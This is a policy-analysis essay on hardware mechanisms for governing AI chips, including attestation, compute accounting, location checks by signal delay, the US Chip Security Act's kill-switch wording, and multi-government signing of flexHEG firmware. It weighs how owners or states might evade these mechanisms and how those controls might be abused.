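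A chip can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it, so a regulator who treated every failure as cheating would accuse some honest owners. Nvidia repairs some chips by permanently disabling faulty memory channels, and genuine chips failed attestation because older versions of its driver software did not recognise the change.

### Counting, classifying and inspecting the work

Compute accounting records how much computation a job used. The H100 already counts operations and traffic over its links, but Nvidia designed these counters for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter if the owner wants to cheat, and says a meter that could resist such an owner still needs research.

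Workload classification tries to identify the type of work chips are doing, for example whether they are training an AI model or running a climate simulation. Training keeps many chips busy at a steady high load and produces typical patterns of traffic between them. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised training across ten model designs with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud settings. Nobody has systematically tested them against owners who disguise their work. O'Gara and colleagues expect some owners to do this by adding irrelevant calculations or dividing a job among several data centres.

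Even honest owners would have reason to worry about a 5% error rate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 jobs are AI training and the classifier gets 5% of each type wrong. It would flag 19 of the training jobs and wrongly flag 49 others.

Detailed workload verification covers the content of the work, such as which data a developer used or how a model scored on a safety test. Petrie and colleagues describe a test in which the developer never sees the questions and the tester never sees the model's weights. The chip would release only the score, and a prototype of this already exists. The questions are kept secret so that a developer can't train a model to do well on that test alone. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *Part III* of the flexHEG report that if suitable chips were scarce, governments could use them only to test finished models. That would need far fewer chips than recording whole training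 runs.

### What Nvidia's chips supported in 2026

Nvidia sells attestation as part of "confidential computing", which also encrypts a customer's data while the chip is working on it. The number of chips that it can cover together ranges from one to 72, depending on the product and mode:

| Product | Chips covered together | Encrypted links between chips? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, standard mode | 1 | Not applicable |
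| H100 and H200, multi-chip mode | 8, with 4 switches | No |
| B200 and B300 servers | Up to 8 | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, with 36 ordinary processors | Yes |

Nvidia left link encryption out of the older multi-chip mode to improve performance. The performance penalty has since fallen. When Nvidia ran a large language model on B300s, confidential computing reduced output by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the load. Nvidia says the Vera Rubin version covers a full rack, and GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* reported that the system was in full production for release in autumn 2026.

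A rack of 72 chips is still small compared with the 2,048 that trained DeepSeek-V3. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, announced a conference talk on extending attestation across several machines and listed some unsolved problems, including how to bind separate components into one trusted system so that nobody can swap in a different device or relay answers from one. Nvidia says its online checking service can handle data centres with thousands of chips. But checking each chip's identity does not show what the chips computed together. A regulator would also need meters that add up the operations in a training run, and some proof that no other chips contributed.

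### A month's accounts for a thousand chips

If such meters existed, an owner could use them to prove that something had not happened. Petrie and colleagues propose that an AI developer could show that it had trained no model above a certain size by accounting for everything its chips did. Take an owner with 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second:

- Thirty days last 2,592,000 seconds, so the chips could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 operations.
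- The signed receipts for the month's jobs add up to 2.1 × 10^24.
- That leaves about 4.9 × 10^23 operations, or 19% of capacity, for the owner to explain.

Idle chips may explain some of the gap. If signed records show that 100 chips sat idle all month, those chips account for 2.6 × 10^23 operations and reduce the gap to 9%. The rest may be time the other chips spent waiting for data, or the owner may have run a job and withheld its receipt.

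In practice, unreported work would be harder to detect, because chips in large training runs spend much of their time below their rated speed. A chip that averaged 40% of that speed would leave 60% of its capacity unaccounted for, even if its owner reported every job. The receipts would therefore have to record time as well as operations, so that a verifier could see which job occupied each chip and for how long.

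The same percentage gap can hide more computation in a larger cluster. In this example, the full 19% gap is about a twentieth of 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An owner of 100,000 such chips with the same gap could hide almost five times that level in a month.

To produce the receipts, each chip would pass on a signed count of operations with its intermediate results, and the next chip would add its own. The chips have to track where each count came from to avoid counting the same work twice. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that an owner could disguise outside computation as data. For example, a developer could use unreported chips to generate training text with a large model, then declare only the training done on that text.

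### How free is the owner to refuse?

Aarne and Petrie argue that reporting gives governments no new coercive power because the owner always knows what the chip is proving and can refuse an unlawful demand. The chip keeps working after a refusal. In their view, this makes the reports deliberate, unlike surveillance, which a state can carry out without the target's knowledge.

A reporting chip can also be simpler because, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) say in *Part II* of the same report, it only needs to show signs of tampering afterwards. A chip that has to guarantee its owner's future behaviour must be able to disable itself permanently before an attacker gets through. Without a self-disabling circuit, there is no shutdown for a false alarm or an intruder to trigger.

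The argument holds up well against someone who wants to switch off a rival's computers, but less well against a government that wants information. If such a government compelled an owner to report, the chip would make the report far more useful because it would be hard to fake. Suppose a ministry orders a cloud company to prove that no customer has trained a model on a banned newspaper's archive. Without attestation, the company could deny that any customer had, and the ministry would have to investigate. If the chips supported attestation, the ministry could demand signed proof and treat a refusal as an admission.

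A reporting agreement works only if refusing to report has serious consequences, such as other countries no longer selling chips to anyone who refuses. But the right to refuse protects people from abuse only if they can bear those consequences. The chip cannot distinguish a persecuted newspaper from a reckless AI laboratory, so laws and courts have to make refusal easy for the newspaper and hard for the laboratory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states commit to using the system only against genuine threats to international security and write protections into national laws or constitutions, though these protections would be weakest in the countries whose citizens most need them.

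The demands could also grow. A government might first ask for proof that a training run stayed below a threshold, then for the exact total, and later for hashes of the training data. Hashes can reveal that a developer used a particular document, because anyone who has a copy can compute its hash and look for a match in the receipts. Petrie and colleagues concede that this kind of record is not necessarily private. For claims too vague for a chip to check, such as whether a model is safe, they suggest that a representative of the verifier could read the detailed records in a controlled setting. A programmable processor that can sign almost any claim is a much broader mechanism than a meter that can sign only a total, even though the processor blocks nothing.

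The chip's manufacturer has a different kind of power, because it decides which identities count as genuine. Verifiers can use the online service described in Nvidia's *API Documentation* to check whether a device's certificate is good, revoked or unknown, and in the published example the result is valid for one day. They can run much of the attestation check locally, but Intel, which offers its own checking service, notes that they still depend on Nvidia for certificate status and approved measurements.

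Attestation cannot block a chip from computing, but it can help others to block its use. If Nvidia revoked a chip's certificate, the chip would still compute, but customers' software might refuse to send it a model. A cloud company could lose every customer that insists on attestation. If the law also required all large data centres to use attested chips, revocation would work much like an off-switch for individual chips.

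A dishonest manufacturer could also forge reports, either by keeping copies of the private keys or by certifying a key that belongs to no real chip. It could use the forged reports to clear a favoured company or incriminate a rival. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that generate their own keys, so the factory would have none to copy, but the manufacturer could still issue a false certificate. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Nvidia's chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia, or a government that could give it orders, might therefore change what the chips measure through new firmware.

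Aarne and Petrie propose putting international inspectors in the factories, having someone other than the manufacturer test the chips, and examining a random sample of finished devices in detail, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but less than a 10% chance if there were 100. Sampling therefore does little to protect a single owner whom someone wants to frame.

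### Missing chips

Attestation cannot stop a violation. If a laboratory trains a forbidden model, its receipts may reveal the breach or leave an obvious gap, but other people still have to respond. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the most malicious users are also the least likely to care about sanctions. A terrorist group with stolen chips would not report. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in similar secure hardware, so even a valid signature is not conclusive.

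A government could cheat more quietly by moving some of its chips to a secret data centre and saying that they were lost or destroyed. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem". A chip that sends no report might be broken, stolen or in use, and attestation cannot show which. If a country had two million AI chips and 1% of them disappeared, the missing 20,000 would make a cluster almost ten times the size of DeepSeek's.

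The excuse is believable only if some chips really go missing, so better record-keeping would help. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of owners, random inspections and a rule that failed chips go to a trusted facility for destruction. Chips could also report their location and log when they were switched off, since an owner might use that time to tamper with them.

Public models would offer another check. If every legitimate model came with training receipts, a developer could not easily release one that it had trained on missing chips. But a military could use such a model privately.

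An authority could also restore confidence by refusing to renew the operating licences of missing chips. That would require an off-switch in every chip, which would give the authority the power over individual owners that a reporting system avoids.

### Why reporting may be more stable than enforcement

It might seem that an agreement based on reports would collapse sooner than one that chips enforce. Aarne and Petrie argue that it could last longer, using a simple model of two rival states. Both can keep the agreement, or one can secretly break it to get ahead in AI. Once the other side finds out, both abandon the agreement and race. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe has a value of 0. Neither side gains by cheating if

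U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

Here U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the cheat's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe.

In their main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Since 1.5 × 0.9 is 1.35, cheating pays only if the cheat's chance of winning is above 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74. The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions:

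| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Cheating pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |

The 10% figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% or more. Aarne and Petrie assume the risk would be higher without international coordination. The value of 1.5 is their own judgement about what states want.

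If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, cheating is never worthwhile, even for a side that is certain to win any race that avoids it. Under Aarne and Petrie's inequality, that threshold is 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third when U(W), the value of winning, is 1.5. They give it as 1/U(W), or two thirds, which does not follow from the inequality.

The case for reporting rests on how likely a state is to win if it cheats. Under a reporting agreement, its rival's chips still work without restriction, so the rival can respond as soon as it detects the violation. This keeps the cheat's chance of winning close to one half. If chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly finds a way around them could gain a much longer lead, because its rival's chips would still be restricted and the rival might be unable to change the rules without the cheat's signature. With the values in the paper's main example,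 a state would do better to keep the agreement if cheating gave it a 60% chance of winning, but would break it if the chance were 80%.

The advantage of reporting depends on quick detection. Monthly reports could give a cheat a lead of several weeks, and missing chips could give it a much longer one. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a reporting agreement could end suddenly, because both sides would have many unrestricted chips ready to run the methods they had agreed to avoid. The danger of a race to use those methods might deter cheating, but it would make any collapse of the agreement worse.

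Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably prefer defeat by a rival to nuclear war or a takeover by AI, although all three outcomes have a value of 0 in the model. If defeat were worth half as much as the agreement, the threshold in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61. The model also leaves out what governments do at home. Two states could keep a stable agreement for decades while each used compulsory reports against its own citizens.

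Cheating is also all or nothing in the model, whereas real evidence would often be unclear. A 9% gap in a month's accounts could come from a secret training run or a badly configured network, and whether the agreement survived might depend on which explanation the other side believed.

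## Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Regulators worried about missing chips could require proof of each chip's location. American officials have a more immediate use for such proof, because smugglers buy restricted AI chips through third countries. Epoch AI notes that US prosecutors have accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a company that was sending the servers on to China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. By early December 2026, the US Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require the industry to check exported chips for such diversion.

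### How a delay limits distance

The most widely discussed check uses the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.
4. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

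Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

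Real replies take longer than the theoretical minimum because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment delays signals, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance from the server. These delays can only make the chip seem farther away, so the server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply. If several servers run the test, the chip must lie where all their circles of possible locations overlap.

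Slowing the replies only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the owner would have to copy its private key onto a device near the server or find a faster route. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second, so with a radio link the 10-millisecond limit would allow a distance of up to 1,500 kilometres. GPS locations are much easier to fake, and GPS signals are too weak to penetrate data centre walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

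*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned paper based on interviews with seven professors, gives a median error of under 100 kilometres for location checks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either figure is good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but a chip in Hanoi, about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, would be harder to tell from one in China.

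Even an exact location doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks can catch people who move chips, but not those renting them from abroad.

### What the Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Licence holders would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

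The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Bill Huizenga's office. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House bill and in June offered a revised text for the annual defence bill. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), requires each exported chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted it. The term covers much more than circuitry:

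- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- signal-delay checks using a trusted server
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone astray

A company could therefore comply without changing its chips at all, if Commerce allowed it to rely on audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so an owner could move anything incriminating to another site before the inspectors came. Rehman also compares the March deadlines with those of the original bill:

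| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement takes effect | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce finishes studying further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| If Commerce considers a further mechanism appropriate | It must require it within two more years | It may require it within two more years |

So improved mechanisms might arrive four years after the law passes, longer than the working life of many AI chips. The June text keeps these deadlines and adds earlier ones that would require Commerce to report to Congress within 210 days and propose regulations within 270.

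All three bills target exported chips, and the June text expressly excludes chips in the United States. But it would give Commerce considerable discretion. Officials could keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, set different requirements for different regions and companies, and add any country to the list of places where a chip must not go.

Congress had not released the final defence bill by December 4, 2026. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Act and two other export-control bills, and that Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval they needed, had agreed on December 3. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will very probably become law, though its exact wording may still change.

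### The clause on kill switches

Supporters say the Act rules out any power to disable chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and quotes a clause as proof. Under that clause in the June text, nothing in the section may be "construed to direct" the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing confines a device to a permitted area.

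Under this wording, Congress is not ordering the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it doesn't prohibit the Secretary from requiring one. A company that sued over such a requirement could cite the clause as evidence of what Congress intended, and might win, but Congress could easily have written an explicit ban.

The Act's other clauses provide for mechanisms beyond location checks. The May 2025 bill would have required Commerce and the Defense Department to study workload verification and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Commerce would then have had to require whatever mechanisms it found appropriate, for purposes including any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary considered appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the study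 of modified functionality when it warns that an attacker could use a security mechanism to disable chips.

By June 2026 the list of things to study no longer included either of those items, but it still included any method the Secretary thought appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". Making a chip stop working after a failed location check would fit that description fairly well.

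The June text does contain other obstacles to a lock. Commerce would have to consult the public, estimate the costs and examine whether each method created new weaknesses in the chips. It could not read the Act as requiring physical changes to hardware for a location check, although a lock might need only new firmware. These requirements would slow a Secretary who wanted a lock and give opponents time to organise. I would not rely on them much in a crisis, and neither should a foreign buyer planning a data centre that has to last for years.

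### The dispute over feasibility and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, MIT Technology Review published a different account from Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act. According to Newsroom America's summary of the article, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives told Foster in private that the company could implement the measures. Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, so the account relies on the memory of Foster, who wants the bill to pass.

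Nvidia's own software is better evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The tool uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool at non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but it gave no start date.

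So the basic measurement works on a large scale. It is less clear whether it works against an owner who is trying to defeat it, and Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) compares ways of locating chips by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are. CSET prefers signal-delay checks backed by physical inspections. The delay checks would cost less than inspections as the number of chips grew, and would be more robust than inventory software or video inspections. CSET concludes that the government could deploy such a system at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET thinks the debate has paid too little attention to its shortcomings.

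Earlier estimates of the cost were lower. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, put a software-only system at under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer gives an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Inspectors and secure firmware would add to that, but $12.5 million is only 0.5% of the value of the chips in the Supermicro case, so cost alone is a weak argument against trying.

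### How a location report becomes a lock

A smuggler who has taken a chip to Shenzhen can stop it from reporting its location by disconnecting it from the network. When the server gets no answer, officials learn that something may be wrong, but the chip keeps working. Investigators may find the seller and stop further sales, but they will rarely get the chip back.

The obvious remedy is to make the chip's operation depend on passing the location check. After a successful test, the server would sign a confirmation that lasted, say, 30 days, and the firmware would slow or stop any chip without a valid confirmation. Whoever signs the firmware could make this change while keeping the same servers, keys and measurements. Owners of existing chips might refuse the update, but new chips could ship with the lock installed.

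A lock would make smuggling much less profitable, because buyers in a country that cannot import the chips legally would pay a large premium for one that works for three years but very little for one that stops within a month. This advantage over reporting explains why some legislators already want more than the Act provides. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a bill requiring licences to operate advanced chips, and a chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect.

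Honest owners would face new risks. If a network fault made one legitimate chip in a thousand fail its check each month, a company with 100,000 chips would lose the use of 100 until someone fixed the fault. Under the June text, the same failures would lead at most to a report, and only after a reasonable time to repair the mechanism. If all the servers went down and renewal dates were evenly spread, about a thirtieth of the world's locked chips would stop working each day. A shorter renewal period would catch smuggled chips sooner but leave less time to repair the servers.

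The lock would also give whoever writes the list of approved places the power to decide where chips may work. Under the Act as drafted in June, adding a country to the list of forbidden destinations would make chips found there evidence of smuggling. If chips locked themselves according to the same list, a Secretary of Commerce could add a country in a dispute with the United States and stop every American AI chip there, including those in hospitals and universities.

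If each chip identifies itself, whoever runs the servers can disable chips more selectively. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia rents chips to a newspaper that the authority dislikes. The server could stop answering that company's chips, which would lock within 30 days while identical chips elsewhere kept working. This would require no rule change, and the operator could blame a technical fault. Petrie and colleagues class location restrictions as discretionary for this reason.

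CSET recommends that a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That would keep Nvidia from judging its own customers. It would offer less protection against pressure from the government, which could threaten to withdraw the certification.

### Anonymous checks

One way to protect individual owners is to hide the chip's identity from the server. The simplest design does this by having the chip run the test instead of the server. The chip sends a random number, the server signs it together with the server's own location, and the chip measures the delay. If the reply arrives quickly enough from an approved place, the chip unlocks itself.

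An operator could then no longer refuse one particular serial number. To lock the Malaysian company's chips, it would have to refuse everybody nearby, which would be hard to do quietly.

The internet address of the request may still reveal the chip's owner, since a large data centre usually has its own address. Sending requests through a relay would hide the address, but a distant relay would add delay and make the chip seem farther from the server. A relay in the same city would add very little delay, but its operator could refuse to serve a particular owner. Anonymity also does not protect a whole region, because a server's operator can switch it off without knowing who uses it.

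The reversed test is also easier to cheat. The chip needs a clock that its owner can't slow down, because a clock running at half speed would time a 26-millisecond reply at 13 milliseconds. And if someone stole a server's signing key, they could set up a false server inside a Chinese data centre and unlock every chip there.

Anonymous location checks are better suited to locking chips than to reporting missing ones. Investigators want to know which chip has disappeared and who bought it, and a fully anonymous check reveals neither. Some cryptographic signatures help a little by hiding a chip's identity but showing whether it has already responded that month, which lets officials count the chips that respond. If a country had imported 10,000 chips and 9,200 responded, officials would know that 800 were missing but not whose they were. They would have to inspect every buyer or ask for the chips'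 identities.

### Servers run by several states

Another safeguard is to divide the servers among governments that don't fully trust one another. How well this works depends on how many of them have to confirm a chip's location. With five states:

| Confirmations a chip needs | States that must refuse in order to lock it | States that must lie in order to unlock a smuggled chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
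| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring only one confirmation protects very well against a hostile government, but it would let a single corrupt server operator unlock any smuggled chip. Requiring all five would let any one state block everyone's chips by withholding its confirmation. Requiring three is a reasonable compromise because no state acting alone could lock or unlock a chip.

Three allied governments could still agree to punish a company. If the checks identify individual chips, a majority can single out an owner just as one operator could, so this safeguard works best with anonymous checks.

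A server in Brussels cannot show that a chip is in Malaysia. Kuala Lumpur is about 10,000 kilometres away and Beijing about 8,000, so a chip in Beijing could delay its reply to seem as far away as Kuala Lumpur. Each of the five states would therefore need servers in South-East Asia, and the countries that hosted them could disconnect them. In regions where only one or two governments were willing to host servers, those governments would hold much of the power that was meant to be divided among the five.

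Dividing the servers among five independent operators lets them stop one another from abusing the location test, but it doesn't change who controls the firmware. If Nvidia alone signs the firmware, it could, without the operators' consent, release a version that accepts different servers, needs fewer confirmations or approves fewer countries, and the US government might be able to order it to do so.

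## Processors that enforce updatable rules

The flexHEG device that Petrie and colleagues propose could divide control of the firmware among governments, unlike a plan that only divides location servers among five states. A second processor, sealed in with each AI chip, would enforce the same rules on every owner and would accept new rules only if several governments had signed them.

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad, came up with the idea. In the original version, chips would check every rule by themselves, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Each set of rules would also limit what later ones could contain. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, doubt that early versions could do either. The limits on later rules matter more here, because without them a device built to enforce one narrow rule can enforce almost any other.

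### The second processor and its enclosure

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest placing this "guarantee processor" on the only path by which data and instructions can reach the AI chip. It can then read whatever passes, encrypt it so that only approved chips can use it, or block it, without relying on the AI chip's own reports of its work. For outside engineers who want to add the device to existing designs, Petrie and Aarne favour putting it in the network card, which already carries the traffic between servers.

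The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from bypassing the guarantee processor. Its sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh, detect attempts to cut through, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. After a breach, the device erases its private keys and can also destroy the AI chip, for example by sending a voltage surge through the circuits or igniting a layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot. Petrie and colleagues would keep the destruction mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Someone who seized control of the updates could then use them to stop a chip but not to destroy it.

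Such an enclosure is hard to make, partly because it must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a modern AI chip without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably break the best existing enclosures, though the cost per chip is hard to estimate.

The design was still at an early stage when its inventors described it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention a prototype made of off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, which was not meant to be fully secure. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes spending about $30 million over three years on a mature prototype. Petrie and Aarne estimate that once a manufacturer began work, chips with the device built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace other chips at the frontier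 of AI development.

### Enforcing a limit on training

A cap on the computing used to train any one model is the simplest useful rule. No single chip can enforce it alone, because each does only a small part of the work, so the guarantee processors have to share their counts:

1. The owner switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each processor sets its counter to zero.
2. Each processor counts the operations that its own chip performs.
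3. When a chip sends data to another, its processor attaches a log. The log lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. For a chip already on the list, it keeps the higher count.
5. The processor adds up the log and blocks any operation that would take the total over the limit.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips exchanged only totals, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, it gets the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

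A developer could try to evade the cap by stopping just below it, saving the model elsewhere and loading it again as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying large amounts of unexplained data, perhaps by three months. If the cap were 10^26 operations, a run of 10^27 would then need ten stages with nine delays between them, adding up to more than two years. Honest developers would face the same delay for new training data unless an auditor vouched for it, which would give auditors some power over who could train quickly.

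A developer could also train several smaller models, each under the limit, and combine them into one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such systems to perform worse than a single large model and suggest setting the limit lower to account for them.

### The power of the update key

A cap of 10^26 operations on training a model is useless for silencing a newspaper or shutting down a hospital's computer system, since neither is likely to train a model that large. Someone who took control of the rules could lower the cap to hold back a rival AI company, but the main attraction of a common rule is that this would also hold back every other company with flexHEG chips.

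The cap is only firmware, however, and the guarantee processor can read and block everything that reaches the chip. Whoever can sign new firmware could replace the cap with a rule that chips must report all work to a ministry or get permission before running anything. New firmware could also stop any chip whose serial number is on a list. Whether the control stays narrow therefore depends on who holds the key that signs updates. If one government holds it alone, that government has general remote control, whatever rule the chips enforce today.

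Publishing the rules would expose a crude abuse, such as a list of targeted serial numbers. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad says the rules should be public and rules out any secret way to shut down an owner's work. But Davidad would let the rules include some confidential data, such as data for testing a model's hacking ability, and someone who had seized control of the rules might hide a target in that data.

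A published rule could also be abusive without appearing so. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a ruleset could throttle a type of AI chip or model that mainly one state uses. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 256 experts in most of its layers. If only Chinese companies built models with more than 200 experts, a rule that slowed all such models would apply to every owner but slow only Chinese models. Its proponents could defend it as a precaution against developers who split a large model into parts to evade the cap. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might collude in this way over a political disagreement, or to make a leading AI power share its technology. They see no clear way to ensure the rules are fully neutral.

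An update can also change who approves later updates. Davidad wants this feature so that one government, or a few, could start the system and later share control with others. But someone who obtained enough signatures just once could use the same feature to concentrate control, by installing firmware that accepts only one key. Replacing the corrupt officials afterwards would not restore the earlier approval rules.

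Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some updates than for others. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within a set range. This would help only if the chip kept the two kinds of update strictly apart. Otherwise, a minor update could replace the code that counts signatures and remove the supermajority requirement.

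Dividing the key also doesn't stop the factory that makes the guarantee processor from tampering with it. Two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock down if the two processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules, but either could stop the chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

### How an update reaches the chips

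Aarne and Petrie describe a basic system in which the approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must all sign a new ruleset. With the checks that Petrie and Aarne propose, it would work like this:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer installs the approvers' public keys in the guarantee processor.
2. The approvers agree on new rules, and each signs the firmware that contains them.
3. The owner loads the firmware by any convenient route. The chip does not need an internet connection.
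4. The processor checks the signatures, ignoring unknown signers and anyone who has signed twice. If it finds enough valid ones, it accepts the update and will not go back to an older version.
5. A clock in the device measures the firmware's lifetime, perhaps three months. If the owner has not loaded a newer version or a signed extension by the end, the chip locks down or falls back to a minimal ruleset.

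The firmware has to expire because owners could otherwise ignore any update that tightened the rules. States could instead ask owners to prove which version they were running and punish those who fell behind. But one state might delay updating until everyone else had installed a strict new rule, and would then be the only one still able to break it. Petrie and colleagues (2024) also considered preventing up-to-date chips from working with outdated ones, but were unsure that this would persuade enough owners to update.

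How long firmware should stay valid is a matter of judgement. If it lasts three months, an owner can ignore an urgent new rule for up to three months. Davidad would like rules that could change as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. But if chips also stopped whenever they missed an update, an hour-long fault in the signing system could stop them worldwide.

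### Five approvers

Suppose that five governments are the approvers, and that for each there is a 10% chance that a captor controls its signature. If the five cases are independent, the chance that the captor controls all of them is 0.1^5, or 0.001%. If three signatures are enough, the chance is the sum of the chances of controlling exactly three, four or five:

10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 = 0.00856, or about 0.86%

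If five governments must all sign a rule, a single refusal blocks it. If each government independently has a 10% chance of refusing to sign a rule that is needed, the rule fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

| Signatures needed | Chance that an abusive rule passes | Chance that a needed rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| A single controller's | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
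| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five approvers to agree makes both abuse and the blocking of needed rules about twelve times less likely than with a single controller. Requiring all five to agree makes abuse far rarer again, but it would block two in every five needed rules. With ten approvers, unanimity would block about 65% of them. Aarne and Petrie observe that under unanimity the approver most willing to take risks sets the level of caution for the whole group, and that a larger group is likely to include someone even more willing to take risks.

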